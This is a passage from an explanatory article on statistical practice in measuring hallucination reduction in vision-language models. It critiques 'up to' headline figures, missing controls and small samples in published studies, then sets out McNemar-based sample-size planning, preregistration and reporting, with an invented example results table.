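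The paper concludes that disrupting image-specific neurons causes hallucination. Its accuracy and F1 scores imply that the false-yes rate rose from about 18% to 23%, while recall fell from 87% to 50%. The disruption mainly made the model miss more of the objects that were there.

A random control matters even more when researchers move a direction from one model to another. Hua, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, found one "hallucinatory" and one "faithful" direction in LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They then used the same directions to steer LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, and hallucination fell there too. This is surprising because separately trained language models generally don't share internal coordinates, so a direction that is meaningful in one may be meaningless in another. The vector added in LLaVA-1.5-7B was also large, 80% as long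 as the activation it changed.

The researchers compared their directions with random ones only when testing how well the directions separate hallucinated from correct words, not when steering. Steering in the opposite direction increased hallucination in all three models, which is useful evidence that the sign matters and that the effect isn't just general damage. Steering with random directions of the same length would show whether these particular directions matter.

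### What "up to" selects

The "up to 76%" reduction in Liu and colleagues' abstract is the result for the best of five models. The five relative reductions average 55%. The paper tests each model on three POPE sets and three parts of AMBER, and the 30 results range from an 80% reduction to a rise of 1.5 points.

Yang and colleagues claim "up to 1.7x reduction". This means that the old rate is about 1.7 times the new one, a relative reduction of roughly 41%. It applies to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model on which they developed the method. The same decoding method did less for the others:

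| Model | CHAIRs | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.8% → 29.6% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 28.4% → 22.6% | 20% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.6% → 38.8% | 20% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 40.6% → 35.2% | 13% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 23.2% → 20.4% | 12% |
| Chameleon-30B | 38.0% → 34.8% | 8% |

The average reduction is about 20%, half the headline figure. With 500 images, the last two reductions are also small enough that chance could explain them.

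Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026) present *ASCD*, a method that steers attention. Their abstract claims a reduction of "up to 38.2%" across five models, three decoding rules and three benchmarks. That allows up to 45 combinations, and the abstract doesn't identify which one produced the number.

The maximum reduction tends to overstate an intervention's effect, even if the intervention works equally well everywhere. Suppose it reduces false yeses by 40% in each of five models, from about 30 to 18 in 200 questions. By chance, the measured reductions will vary with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The largest of the five will be about 60% on average, so a paper could report "up to 60%" when the true effect is 40%. Testing more models or benchmarks raises the expected maximum further.

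An "up to" figure also leaves out which metric was used, and papers sometimes mislabel their metrics. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) swaps the names of the two CHAIR formulas. A reader who compares its CHAIRs score with another paper's might be comparing a rate per mention with a rate per caption.

### What the papers report

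The table compares what four of these papers report alongside their main reductions. Four papers are too few to represent the field, but they differ widely.

| Study | Repeated seeds | Interval for the reduction | Paired test of the reduction | Recall | Random control for the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandhu and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | One set of heads |
| Liu and colleagues | Only for the random control | No | No | Not for the main results | Three of five models |
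| Yang and colleagues | No | No | No | No, but human ratings | Yes |
| Hua and colleagues | Five | No | No | No, but caption length | No, but reversed steering |

Sandhu and colleagues report the most complete statistics. Most of the criticisms above rely on the lengths, token limits and recall they reported, and their paper would have looked stronger if it had given only the 37.8% reduction.

Unlike the other three, the human ratings by Yang and colleagues don't depend on COCO's object list. Three students rated 500 answers for each method on a scale of 1 to 5. The score for avoiding hallucination rose from 3.25 to 3.87 with the decoding method, while the score for fluency and description fell from 3.99 to 3.85. The paper doesn't mention whether the raters knew which method had produced each answer.

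Hua and colleagues give t-tests and Cohen's $d$ only for the directions they found, not for the reductions. But they print means and standard deviations over five runs, which is enough for a rough check. Their greedy baseline varies by 0.9 to 2.4 points between runs, so each seed must have drawn new images. Treating the runs as independent gives these intervals:

| Model | CHAIRs | Fall in points (95% interval) | Relative reduction |
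|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 29.6% → 25.2% | 4.4 (2.5 to 6.3) | 15% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.4% → 41.1% | 8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) | 17% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 45.4% → 38.5% | 6.9 (1.7 to 12.2) | 15% |

All three intervals exclude zero, and average caption length barely changed in the first two models and rose in the third. The reduction of 15% to 17% is smaller than the 40% that Liu and colleagues reported for LLaVA, but it is based on hundreds of hallucinated captions rather than ten false "yes" answers.

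## Planning a study and writing up its result

Many weaknesses in the published studies came from decisions researchers made before running the final test. This section describes how to plan a hypothetical study that halves the output of 20 attention heads in a vision-language model and measures the effect on captions of COCO photographs.

### The order of decisions

The claim determines which comparisons the study needs. Here, the claim is that when these heads are halved, the model mentions fewer absent objects without mentioning fewer real ones, and that halving other heads wouldn't have the same effect. The study therefore needs a baseline with equal object recall and a control that halves randomly chosen heads.

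The next decision is the primary metric, the score on which the conclusion will rest. Researchers who compute six scores before choosing will tend to choose the one that fell most. CHAIRs suits a claim about captions and gives a yes-or-no result for each image. CHAIRi and POPE can be secondary results.

The next step is to choose the smallest reduction that matters, in percentage points. This study uses 5 points, or one caption in 20. A useful minimum is the reduction achieved by a trivial change, such as ending the baseline model's captions a little earlier.

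The study also needs a limit on lost recall, here 2 points. Researchers can claim that the loss is acceptable only if its whole confidence interval lies below that limit. A non-significant fall in recall isn't enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same logic in its equivalence tests, with bounds set in advance.

Researchers divide the images into three sets that don't overlap. They use one to find the attention heads, another to choose the scaling strength, and the third only for the final test. Sandhu and colleagues ran their random-head control on different images from the main test, and the adapter's score differed greatly between the two sets. Running the control on the main test images keeps that difference out of the comparison.

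The controls in this plan are the baseline stopped early to match recall, 19 random sets of 20 heads from the same layers, and a blind audit of some of the scored errors. These controls must be settled before anyone can work out how many images and seeds the study needs.

### How many images

Power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant difference if there is a real one of a given size. The usual target is 80% power with a 5% significance level. If $d$ is the share of discordant pairs and $\delta$ the expected difference, the number of images is

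$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d}+0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Medical researchers use the same formula. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, for example, used it to plan a comparison of two malnutrition screening tools in cancer patients.

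In Sandhu and colleagues' study, about 28% of the pairs were discordant. With a quarter discordant and a 5-point difference, the formula gives

$$n=\frac{(0.980+0.418)^2}{0.0025}\approx 782.$$

The table gives rounded results for other values:

| Discordant pairs | 2-point difference | 5-point difference | 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2,940 | 470 | 120 |
| 25% | 4,900 | 780 | 190 |
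| 35% | 6,870 | 1,100 | 270 |

Many CHAIR studies use 500 images. If a quarter of pairs are discordant, a sample of that size has only about 61% power to detect a 5-point difference, and the smallest difference it can detect with 80% power is 6.2 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) made the same point about language benchmarks, where small test sets can reliably detect only large improvements.

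Small studies also overestimate the effects they find. If the true fall is 2 points, a study with 500 images has about a 14% chance of a significant result. Only an observed fall above about 4.4 points would be significant, so significant falls would average about 5.5 points, nearly three times the true effect.

The share of discordant pairs is the hardest value to guess. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for it. It is at least the difference between the two rates and, unless the two models' errors are negatively related, at most

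$$p_1+p_2-2p_1p_2.$$

For rates of 50% and 45%, the share of discordant pairs can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so the study needs between about 155 and 1,570 images. A pilot on the tuning images narrows this range, but not by much if the pilot is small. If 25 of 100 pilot pairs are discordant, the uncertainty in that share still leaves a range of about 540 to 1,070 images.

Sample-size software can also give the wrong number of items. Kotawala warns against multiplying a calculator's sample size for an unpaired comparison by one minus the correlation between the models. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, this shortcut gives 515 items with three common tools, but the correct number is 1,028.

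The free program G*Power has a function for McNemar's test. It needs the share of discordant pairs and an odds ratio, as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains. In the planned study, 15% of captions would be fixed and 10% broken, so the discordant share is 25% and the odds ratio is 1.5. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact test needs more pairs than the mid-p version. In the planned study, that would mean roughly 40 more images.

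For POPE's false-yes rate, the formula gives the number of questions to ask about absent objects. Researchers have to increase this number because several questions share an image.

If a published result has a p-value just below 0.05 and the true effect equals the published one, a replication with the same number of images has only about a 50% chance of a significant result. Reaching 80% power takes about twice as many images.

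### Images or seeds

An intervention with greedy decoding and no training needs only one run, so the whole budget can go to images and controls.

When captions are sampled, researchers can detect smaller differences by adding images or by generating several captions per image. In Miller's example with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But under his assumptions, one answer to each of about 610 questions would also reach 7.5 points, with less than a third as many answers. Adding images is therefore better when labels already exist, as they do for COCO. Extra captions are better when people would have to annotate each new image, or when the test set is fixed. Wang's finding that sampling noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions matters most in those cases.

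Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In his true-or-false example, greedy decoding removes the sampling noise but leaves the variance per question at 1/4, the same as with one sampled answer. Averaging many sampled answers reduces it to 1/12. The decoding rule should match the way people will use the model.

If the intervention involves training, the choice between adding images and training more adapters depends on which source of error is larger. In the earlier example with five adapters and 500 images, doubling the images lowers the standard error of the relative reduction from 3.6% to 2.7%, while doubling the adapters lowers it only to 3.4%. With 5,000 images, doubling the adapters lowers it to 1.3%, slightly below the 1.4% from doubling the images. Training usually costs far more than captioning, so adding images is likely to be the cheaper way to reduce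 the error until the study has several thousand of them.

### What to fix in advance and what to release

Before captioning the test images, researchers should write down and date:

- the primary metric, the smallest reduction that matters and the limit on lost recall
- the test image identifiers and the number of seeds
- the prompt, decoding rule, token limit and scorer version
- the exact statistical test, and how they will treat empty captions and unclear answers
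- the heads, the scaling strength and the rule for drawing random heads.

They can still run other analyses later if they label them as exploratory.

A null test takes little effort and checks the code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, which should show no real difference. The planned study can run an equivalent test by applying the intervention with a scaling factor of 1. With greedy decoding on the same hardware, the captions should match the baseline's almost exactly.

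The most useful file to release has one row per image, condition and seed. Each row needs the image identifier, the caption, the hallucinated and total mentions, and the number of annotated objects named in the caption. A file with 800 captions of about 90 words each is roughly half a megabyte. Other researchers can then run any paired test, bootstrap CHAIRi or rescore the captions with another program. They can also caption the same images with their own method and compare the two methods directly.

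*evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for paired comparisons of this kind. In its reanalysis of a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks weren't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### What conferences require

The checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors should state what variation the bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether each bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. A paper can meet these requirements by reporting a standard deviation over five greedy-decoding runs with different seeds, yet still give no uncertainty over images. Authors may also answer "no" with a reason, and NeurIPS tells reviewers that such answers are typically not grounds for rejection.

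AAAI (2025), which runs another large AI conference, asks for the number of runs, the range of values tried for each setting, and appropriate statistical tests. For its 2027 conference, AAAI tells reviewers to ignore promises to release code or data after acceptance.

ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for language-processing conferences, uses a checklist to ask authors whether a result is a single run, a mean or a maximum, and which implementation of the metric produced it. It also tells authors not to tune settings on the test data, except in special circumstances. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), accepted papers now include the completed checklist, so readers can compare the answers with the paper.

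None of these checklists has an item for per-image results or a sample-size calculation. Some researchers think the statistical requirements already go too far. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, accepts that the single line about error bars NeurIPS used in 2021 was a reasonable check on whether results are stable, but calls the later additions "statistics creep". Asking for per-image results would partly address his complaint, because it would let readers choose their own analysis without adding rules about error bars.

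### A model table and paragraph

All the numbers below are invented. The plan called for about 780 images, and the study used 800. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, and the last three columns compare the intervention with the condition in each row.

| Condition | CHAIRs | Words | Object recall | Fall in points | Relative reduction | Fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 88 | 79.0% | 6.5 (3.1 to 9.9) | 13.5% (6.6% to 20.0%) | 126 / 74 |
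| Baseline, stopped early | 45.5% | 80 | 77.8% | 4.0 (0.6 to 7.4) | 8.8% (1.3% to 15.7%) | 114 / 82 |
| Intervention | 41.5% | 86 | 77.8% | – | – | – |
| Random heads, mean of 19 sets | 48.2% | 88 | 78.9% | – | – | – |

A good results paragraph for these data would be:

> Halving the output of the 20 selected heads lowered CHAIRs on 800 test images from 48.0% to 41.5%, a fall of 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 3.1 to 9.9) and a relative reduction of 13.5% (6.6% to 20.0%). The intervention removed all hallucinated objects from 126 captions and introduced them into 74 that had none (exact McNemar p = 0.0003). Mean caption length fell from 88 to 86 words. Object recall fell by 1.2 points (0.5 to 1.9), within the preset limit of 2. CHAIRs was 4.0 points lower (0.6 to 7.4) than for a baseline stopped early at the same recall. CHAIRs for the 19 random sets of heads ranged from 46.8% to 49.6%.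 Decoding was greedy and the method involves no training, so the 19 seeds varied only the choice of random heads. The supplement contains the captions and per-image counts.

A poor paragraph about the same data would be:

> Our method significantly reduces object hallucination by 13.5 ± 0.0% (p < 10⁻¹⁵, five seeds), which proves that the selected heads make the model ignore the image.

The poor version doesn't name the metric or give either rate, so readers can't tell whether 13.5% is a relative reduction or a fall in percentage points. The "± 0.0" is the standard deviation over five greedy runs that produced identical captions. The interval over images is 6.6% to 20.0%. The p-value is calculated with every image counted five times, as if the intervention had fixed 630 captions and broken 370.

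It also leaves out the 74 broken captions, the caption lengths, the drop in recall and the random heads. Without the early-stopping control, readers can't know that 2.5 of the 6.5 points disappear at equal recall. Its explanation of the cause is unsupported, because the study measured which objects the captions named and did not test how the model used the image.
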